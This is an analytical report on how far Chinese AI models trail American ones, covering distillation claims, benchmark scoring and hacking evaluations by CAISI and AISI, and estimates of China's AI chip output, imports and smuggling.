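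The agencies go further and call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but those show how much effort the companies made, not how much their models gained. As thezvi points out, Moonshot would have distilled Claude even if it helped only a little. Proof that a company distilled a model is therefore weak evidence that the company needed distillation to do well. Better evidence would come from comparing two copies of a model, one trained with the distilled data and one without.

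Some details of the notice are also hard to accept as written. The agencies list a dozen American models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5, released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September. DeepSeek may have used these two for later models in the same series, but it could not have used them to train the R1 that shocked the markets.

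The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. But that data was probably cheap to obtain. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million tokens, even ten billion tokens would cost $500,000, less than a tenth of the published figure. The omission is large only if the true cost includes what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce such data without American models.

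The agencies advise American companies to look for accounts that run day and night, and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that companies can move suspected accounts to weaker models without telling the users. An honest customer who runs automated software all night could get worse answers without knowing why.

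### Whether officials and commentators learned

Governments tested K3 much sooner than they had tested R1. On July 23, a week after K3 was announced, the US and British testing bodies published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American body had not published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models until September 30, 2025, eight months after the panic over R1. Financial analysts also raised doubts sooner about K3. One at Morningstar warned within days that developers of open models often tune them to do well on tests, and another noted that K3 was not nearly as cheap relative to American models as R1 had been.

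The political conclusions changed less. In January 2025 Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to cancel President Biden's order on AI, which Sacks believed had hampered American companies. Eighteen months later he again cited a Chinese model as an argument against regulation at home. Anthropic again wanted more protection from Chinese rivals. Thorbecke, in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI*, revived the Sputnik comparison to argue that America needs open models of its own. Any of them may be right, but if people already held a conclusion before a release, the release probably didn't persuade them of it.

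Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that many Americans are "still living in the DeepSeek shock". Measurements keep showing Chinese models behind, but people worry that they miss some hidden advantage. Qian thinks these people mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for usable capability, and single examples for general trends. For example, commentators cite Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, who returned to China after his doctorate in Pittsburgh, as a sign that the country is winning back its best scientists. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

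Qian's psychological explanation is hard to test and rests partly on conversations in Washington. A rival can also be catching up even if it always trails. K3's provisional score on Epoch AI's index of model ability lay exactly on the Chinese trend line, according to thezvi, who put K3 about six months behind the best American models. That gap is smaller than before, and thezvi adds that a month now brings more progress than it used to. K3 should not have shocked someone who knew the trend, though the trend itself might already have been good reason to worry.

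Analysts who state their expectations beforehand can more easily tell whether a release is a surprise or a vivid reminder of what they already expected. Elon Musk had suggested that a Chinese model might approach America's best by the first quarter of 2027. K3 arrived at least five months before the end of that quarter, so Musk can judge whether it is good enough to count and, if it is, how far off his estimate was. Officials who gave no date can't check their expectations this way, and could be just as alarmed by every new Chinese release.

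## Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models in months

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on April 24, 2026. The company's own test results put it about level with American models released two months earlier. A week later, US government testers put the gap at about eight months. Both estimates could have been made in good faith, because a gap in months depends on which tests are used, which models are compared and which dates are counted from.

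The testers worked for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and published enough detail for outsiders to follow most of the calculation.

### The nine tests

CAISI (2026) compared V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks, or fixed sets of problems, in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It ran V4 Pro itself on cloud servers, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by V4 Pro, by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released one day earlier, and by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

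| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
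| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| **Overall score** | | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **800 ± 28** |

Two of the benchmarks are held out, meaning that their questions are not public and developers cannot easily train a model on them. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside companies may have seen.

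DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and most of CAISI's scores support that. V4 Pro scored within five points of Opus 4.6 on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks and beat it on four of those six. But it trailed Opus by 14 to 17 points on the other three (the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), and DeepSeek's technical report covered none of them.

CAISI's method also gives extra weight to the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst. It weights each domain equally, then divides that weight equally among the domain's tests, and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test each. In a score based only on these nine tests, those three would carry half the weight, instead of the third they would carry if every test counted equally. Neither weighting is wrong, but someone who cares mainly about mathematics would find V4 Pro almost level with the best American model.

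V4 Pro may have done badly on the held-out tests because DeepSeek had tuned it to do well on public ones, or because it is weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. The hacking result fits the second explanation better, since V4 Pro also did badly on that test, which CAISI does not count as held out.

### Turning scores into points

A plain average of percentages would be misleading because some tests are much easier than others. CAISI therefore used an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams whose questions differ in difficulty. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ (theta) and each problem as an exam question with a difficulty δ (delta). The chance that the model solves the problem is then:

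> P = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

CAISI took the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and found the model abilities and problem difficulties that best fit them. On this scale, a model solves a problem half the time when its ability equals the problem's difficulty, 73 percent of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 88 percent when it is two units higher. The method can compare models that took different tests because it accounts for difficulty, so 60 percent on a hard test may show more ability than 80 percent on an easy one.

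CAISI then put the abilities on the same kind of scale as Arena's ratings, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. (The odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing.) GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4 Pro:

> 10^((1260 − 800)/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves the task about 93 percent of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61 percent of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 99.6 percent of the time. The same gap can therefore make a large difference to difficult work and almost none to routine work.

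The method also assumes that a model with a higher score is better at everything, so the score summarizes many tests fairly well but predicts the result of any one test poorly. For example, Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4 Pro, which should give it about three times V4 Pro's odds on every problem, yet V4 Pro beat it on four benchmarks.

### Turning points into months

To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI found the first American model to reach V4 Pro's level, which was GPT-5. OpenAI released it on August 7, 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's best models, and the American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

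The 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score makes little difference to this result. If GPT-5 scored about 800 points, the best American models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months up to GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month, so 28 points is about half a month of progress. Choosing between DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's changed the answer by six months, and the margins of error in the table don't account for that choice.

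Epoch AI provides a useful check because it has no part in the government's work on China. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. In figures from September 2026, V4 Pro scored 149.2, which matches it with nearly the same American model as CAISI did.

Some scores are much less certain than V4 Pro's in CAISI's tests. Epoch AI gave Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that alarmed Washington in July, 157.3 points, with a 90 percent interval of 154.7 to 159.7. The trend line for the world's best models passed 157.3 in February 2026, about five months before K3 came out. But the line passed the bottom of K3's interval in early December and the top in mid-April, so K3 could have been three to seven months behind.

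On Epoch AI's index, the best models gained about 6 points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and they have gained about 14 a year since. A seven-month lag used to equal 3.5 points and now equals about 8, so the capability gap between American and Chinese models could more than double even if China stayed seven months behind.

### Why hacking gives a different answer

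K3 looked very close to the best American models on the tests Moonshot chose to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 of these tests and found that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

The joint US-British hacking test that NIST published in July produced a different result. Testers from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) first asked K3 to build working attacks from 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any program on the victim's computer. K3 never managed this, while the best American models did it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

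In a second test, the models had to break into a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so they were comparing the most the models could do, not what an ordinary customer would get. They also had less evidence about K3 than about the other models. Its overall hacking score came only from the 41 browser flaws, so CAISI and AISI gave it a wider margin of error.

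In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI had already tried to express the hacking gap in months. On 70 short tasks, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models four months older. Both were further behind on the simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older, and V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking when it came out.

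AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It treated the network results as the weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also could not tell whether the Chinese models stopped because they did not know how to take the next step or because they lost track of a long plan. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a slightly longer gap of six to seven months, based on an October 2026 comparison in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model.

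The position may have changed again since then. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports tests of it by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The model scored 64 percent on the firm's hacking index, up from K3's 41, and 67 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests sustained command-line work, up from 13.

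K3.1 Pro's other scores vary widely. On a test of research-level physics, it improved only from 23 to 25 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32 percent. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro is 9 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on long programming tasks but 30 points behind on scientific computing. Moonshot took some of these scores from other testers who worked under different conditions, so small differences mean little, though the 30-point gap is large enough to matter.

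### Why the published figures differ

American officials often say that China is "three to six months" behind. The phrase does not specify a test, a model or a starting date, so nobody can check it. Stanford's 2.7 percent gap comes from votes on Arena, and to convert it into months, an analyst would need to know how fast Arena scores rise. Other estimates come with a method, but they differ for several reasons.

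*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The estimates come from about 110 comparisons across 17 benchmarks, each measuring the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model reaching it. By this method, DeepSeek's R1 was 4.3 months behind OpenAI's o1-preview.

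That supports CAISI's use of held-out tests, but part of the difference could come from how private tests are run. To keep their questions secret, testers often use outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a fault in the host's setup can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro itself. Also, all the reasoning benchmarks in the LessWrong analysis are private, so open models may do worse on them because they test reasoning, not because the questions are secret.

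The estimated gap depends on the index, even when someone else chooses the tests. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and found V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another general index, V4 Pro was more than eight months behind. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives Intelligence Index scores of 52 for V4 Pro and 60 for GPT-5.5.

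Many estimates compare open models with closed ones, which is not the same as comparing China with the United States. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average. The gap was never less than four months, and it reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. Epoch AI found that open models were only three months behind closed ones over almost the same period.

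One reason is that Meta, an American company, made some of the best open models in the early years. The distinction matters less today. The LessWrong analysis gives almost the same results from July 2024 onwards if it leaves out non-Chinese open models.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI (2026) found that open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. It recalculated its index many times with randomly resampled test results and used a generous rule, under which an open model had caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months. The average difference was 8 points, which is nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

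A model's measured lag depends on which dates are used. Sebastian Raschka, an AI engineer, tracks how far open models lag, using one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index so that every model faces the same standard. According to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), Raschka found K3.1 Pro 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released its weights, and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grew only because 29 days had passed, as neither model had changed. Counting only to October 23, when customers could first use K3.1 Pro over the internet, gives a lag of 52 days.

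Release dates also don't show how long a company had a model before selling it. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. Suppose an American company holds a model for four months after training it, and a Chinese company holds a similar one for one month. If the Chinese model is released seven months after the American one, it finished training ten months after it. An estimate of when China could build a given model should use the training dates, but companies rarely publish them.

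Unreleased models on either side can distort estimates of the gap, and Epoch AI warns that its own estimates may be too low for this reason. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their leading models, so outsiders probably see more of what Chinese models can do than of what American models can do.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take a human expert. Open models were 4.4 months behind by that measure, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The table compares the main estimates.

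| Source | Period or date | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as given by CAISI | April 2026 | V4 Pro, on tests DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | V4 Pro, on the Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 |
| AISI | July 2026 | V4 Pro, on short hacking tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro, in five domains | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 (range 4–14) |
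| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Best open and closed models | 4 (6 by a stricter rule) |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Open and closed models | 4–6 on public tests, 8–10 on private |
| Mozilla, as given by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed models, in hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka, as given by Head Topics | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first closed model to match it | 3 |

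The figures show no clear trend, although the most recent is one of the smallest. At K3's release, Raschka's index also put it only 95 days behind, while Epoch AI's put it about five months behind, so Raschka's index tends to give short gaps. An analyst who wants to know whether China is catching up should follow one measure over time, as AISI did when it found the gap in hacking ability narrowing. The result may still depend on the measure, since the LessWrong analysis found the gap between open and closed models growing after January 2025.

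All of these estimates give the age of the American models that Chinese ones have now matched, not the time China will need to match the newest ones. AISI saw two of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The open models in its July comparison had matched only models released by February, so the comparison could not show how long the April advances would take to copy.

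### Can outsiders trust CAISI's figure?

Nobody outside CAISI can fully check PortBench, because CAISI has not published the questions. If PortBench happened to suit the way American companies train their models, DeepSeek could not show it. But publishing the questions would let developers train on them, which would ruin the test. CAISI has promised a detailed description, which would help. It could also let a trusted outside group inspect the questions, or publish them itself once it has stopped using them.

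CAISI is also part of a government that has an interest in its findings. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, administers chip export controls and promotes American technology abroad. Some of CAISI's work is openly about Chinese politics. For example, CAISI (2025) tested how often Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and reported rates of about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

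The government's preferred answer is less clear. A large gap makes American models look like the better purchase and suggests that the export controls are working. A small gap would help officials argue for tighter controls or more money for American AI. These interests could bias the figure in either direction, so they are a reason to check it rather than assume it is too high.

CAISI's main defence is that it fixed its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, so it could not drop the tests on which DeepSeek did well. It also published margins of error for its scores and reported findings that favoured DeepSeek, including its lower costs. These are good safeguards against choosing evidence after seeing the results, but CAISI could still have chosen tests that were likely to favour American models. It had already found in December 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking trailed American models at hacking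 and software tasks, so it could have expected another Chinese model to do badly at them.

Agreement from outside CAISI is better evidence. Epoch AI also placed V4 Pro next to GPT-5, and the LessWrong analysis found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests. AISI's figure for short hacking tasks is lower, at five months, though V4 Pro lagged further on the network attack. Eight months is therefore a credible estimate for CAISI's mix of skills, but it would be more useful with a range. CAISI gives a margin of error for V4 Pro's score but not for the gap in months, the number officials are most likely to repeat.

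### Cost, adoption and military use

V4 Pro is cheap for what it can do. CAISI compared its costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it judged closest in ability and price. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. AISI found a much bigger difference when it compared V4 Pro with a larger American model, Claude Opus 4.5. On hacking tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28.

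A low price can make up for some lack of ability because the user can afford more attempts. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If it has a 10 percent chance of success per attempt and the attempts are independent, it would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, close to the best American models' success rate on a single attempt. But the simulated network had no defenders, and a real company might notice the first few failures and shut the attacker out.

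A model's adoption can also differ greatly from its ability. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, yet in its first month people downloaded it only a tenth as often as they had downloaded R1. By August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers to many companies' models, were Chinese open models. But closed models had earned 96 percent of OpenRouter revenue between May and September 2025. The two figures cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that developers use cheap Chinese models for large volumes of work and pay much more for American ones when they need them.

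Open models can also be hard to run. Mozilla's recommended setup for K3 needs at least 64 AI chips, which most people who are free to download the model don't have. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading model in Mozilla's comparison, a larger gap than one would expect from the 4.4-month figure.

Armed forces can take years to absorb AI, so when soldiers can use a model may matter more than when it was released. An armed force can run an open model on its own closed network without sending data to the developer, so a Chinese unit could use V4 Pro without DeepSeek's servers. If it had V4 Pro working within a year, it would be ahead of an American unit that took three years to approve GPT-5.5, whatever the gap between the two models at release.

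## Estimating China's supply of AI chips

Running a model on a closed military network and training its successor both require chips. Chips are easier to track than model files, which anyone can copy, because they are made in a few factories, shipped across borders and powered from the grid, and each of these leaves traces that outsiders can find. Chips are also scarce. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that AI companies' leaders consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the limit on how fast they can expand.

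Analysts estimate China's supply of AI chips to judge how many models it can train and how many copies of them it can run. The estimates are also the main evidence on whether American export controls work. Since October 2022, these controls have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them.

### From wafers to computing power

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC now manufactures most of the processors in them. SMIC prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, then cuts it into pieces called dies. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip of 2026, contains two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A wafer has room for roughly 140 dies of that size.

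Many dies have defects that stop them from working. The share that works, called the yield, falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. The same defect rate would give a yield of 35 percent for the Ascend 950's dies and 18 percent for the 665-square-millimetre dies of Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the new dies smaller to raise the yield.

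To take invented numbers for the rest, suppose SMIC uses 5,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950 and 80 percent of the chips survive assembly. A year's output would then be:

> 60,000 wafers × 140 dies × 0.35 × 0.80 ÷ 2 dies per chip ≈ 1.18 million chips

Analysts then convert the chips into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. An Ascend 950 is about half as fast, so 1.18 million of them equal about 590,000 H100s.

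Four of these inputs are uncertain: the number of wafers, the yield, the assembly losses and the relative speed. If each is off by a factor of 1.25 and the errors all push the estimate the same way, the estimate is off by a factor of 1.25^4, or about 2.4. The true figure could then be anywhere from 240,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical combined error would be closer to a factor of 1.25^2, or about 1.6, which gives a range of 380,000 to 920,000.

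Published inputs to these estimates often differ widely. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and calls the figure conservative. World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives about 30,000 a month that year for all Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's Ascend chips also share SMIC's production lines with phone chips and with rival AI chips from Cambricon, which aimed to make 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. An analyst who adds up every company's target may therefore count the same wafers twice.

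How fast Huawei's chips are relative to Nvidia's depends on the task. The version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with the fastest memory does arithmetic half as fast as Nvidia's H100 but reads memory about as quickly. World Journal says Nvidia's best chip has about four times the computing power of Huawei's best, while Epoch AI puts the ratio at nearly seven.

### When memory is the limit

Huawei can turn wafers into AI chips only if it can get the other parts. An AI chip usually needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China makes little HBM, so Huawei's output is limited by whichever runs out first, processors or memory.

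The United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on December 2, 2024, and began enforcing them on December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent seven million stacks of HBM to China in the month between. They put China's total purchases at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. They expected SMIC to make processors for about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2025, but thought the memory shortage would limit Huawei to 805,000.

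For 2026 they forecast a fall. Chinese factories would make about two million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, whereas with unlimited memory Huawei could make more than five million. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is instead 1.5 million chips, nearly double the 2025 figure:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
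| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues were close about Chinese HBM, which supplies enough for 240,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate. But their forecast of a fall assumed no smuggling, and they expected foreign memory to run out sooner. They also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed the 950PR to use it for the stage when a model reads a user's prompt, which needs less memory speed than writing the answer. Forecasts based on a shortage need to allow for such redesigns.

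Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips is also an estimate, though people familiar with Huawei's plans gave the Wall Street Journal the same total. Those chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or about 6 percent using the high estimate for Huawei and the low estimate for Nvidia.

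### Imported and rented chips

China can also get chips from Nvidia. The US government barred sales of Nvidia's H200 until President Trump reversed the policy in December 2025. A rule that followed in January limited exports to half the number of chips that American customers received, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Beijing then became the main obstacle to imports. In November 2026, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting approval. Several Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year in computing power. Chinese officials could add them to the country's supply by approving their import.

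Two unnamed people gave the figure of 600,000, which can be checked against Nvidia's accounts. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China in the latest quarter. Even at $20,000 a chip, that would be only 120,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold the rest in other quarters or through other buyers, or the stockpile may be smaller than reported. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments without giving a reason.

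Chinese companies have also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500. If each had a quarter of an H100's speed, a figure made up for illustration, three million of them would add 750,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Huawei's output. Estimates of China's supply can therefore differ greatly depending on whether they count orders or only deliveries.

Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 American rule barred exports of advanced chips "for" Chinese companies but did not clearly forbid renting to them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. An analyst might count some chips twice, once as imports and again as computing abroad. For example, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China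 under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each licensed Chinese company could buy up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced a rule that it said would stop companies getting round the controls through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). Chip sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a Chinese company access to computing power above a set limit, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects sellers to keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. Those records could give officials a much better count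 of rented chips, unless Chinese customers hide behind new intermediaries.

### Counting smuggled chips

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, controlled AI chips into China that year, and expected larger schemes to follow. For 2024, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated a median of about 140,000 chips and a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The range is the spread of results from a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each uncertain input, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and recalculated the total. If the median was right, smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024.

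Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated chip smuggling through 2025 in two ways. One started with indictments and news reports alleging that chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s had been diverted. Epoch AI reduced that total to account for doubtful cases, then divided it by the estimated share of smuggling that investigators detect. Its median estimate for that share was 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80 percent (a note gives the upper end as 60), based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

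The estimate depends mostly on the analyst's guess at the detection rate. If chips equivalent to 150,000 H100s are known to have reached China, the total is about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent. Better policing can also look like more smuggling, because a large new indictment raises the estimate unless the analyst raises the detection rate too.

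The other method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each handled. Its median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first method. Epoch AI combined the two into a median estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smugglers had supplied about a third of China's AI computing power, and at the top of the range, more than half. The rough agreement between the methods is only modestly reassuring because they rely on some of the same news reports.

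### Two surprises for the Commerce Department

In August 2023, while US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. Many in Washington had expected US export controls to keep that process out of China's reach. Raimondo told Congress the next month that there was no evidence SMIC could make such chips at scale. Analysts already had evidence that SMIC could make them, because the research firm TechInsights had found a similar SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine in 2022. But taking apart a phone doesn't show how many chips a factory can make. Huawei later sold millions of the phones.

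The second surprise was the number of chips. On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", as Colaco quotes him. Patel and colleagues called that figure "significantly off the mark". They estimated 805,000 and Epoch AI estimated about 800,000, both about four times Kessler's upper limit.

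Kessler may have counted only what Chinese factories could produce. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei had also obtained 2.9 million Ascend dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of American controls, enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs. If they are right, the TSMC dies can't explain the whole difference between the estimates, because SMIC's own factories could make far more than 200,000 chips.

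The higher figure is also unproven, and the two estimates behind it are not fully independent because Epoch AI uses some of SemiAnalysis's data. Huawei's revenue offers a rough check. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) puts Huawei's AI chip sales at $7.5 billion in 2025. Sales of 200,000 chips would imply an average price of $37,500, close to the $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for a far more powerful Nvidia chip. Sales of 800,000 would imply about $9,400, half the price Epoch AI assumes for the Ascend 950DT. Huawei may have kept many chips for its own data centres, or the true number may lie between the two.

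Kessler also warned Congress against "a false sense of security", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). A range, with a note on whether it included foreign parts, would have supported that warning better than a single low upper limit.

### Who gains from a wrong number

Huawei has reasons to overstate or understate how many AI chips it makes. A high figure attracts customers and state support, while a low one may discourage Washington from tightening export controls. Huawei has also hidden where its parts come from. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Investigators later took apart a Huawei 910C chip and found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Physical evidence like this is more reliable than Huawei's announcements, but it covers only the chips that someone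 has opened.

*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months and admitted that it could not meet demand. The admission is believable because other evidence shows a shortage, but it is also a way for Huawei to advertise how popular its chips are.

Chinese AI companies have their own reasons to praise Huawei. World Journal reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI companies that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind American ones and that the only problem was production capacity, which he expected to ease in about five years. Epoch AI puts the lag at about four years. It also says that DeepSeek had to return to Nvidia chips after Huawei's own engineers could not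 complete a training run for DeepSeek's R2 model on Ascend chips.

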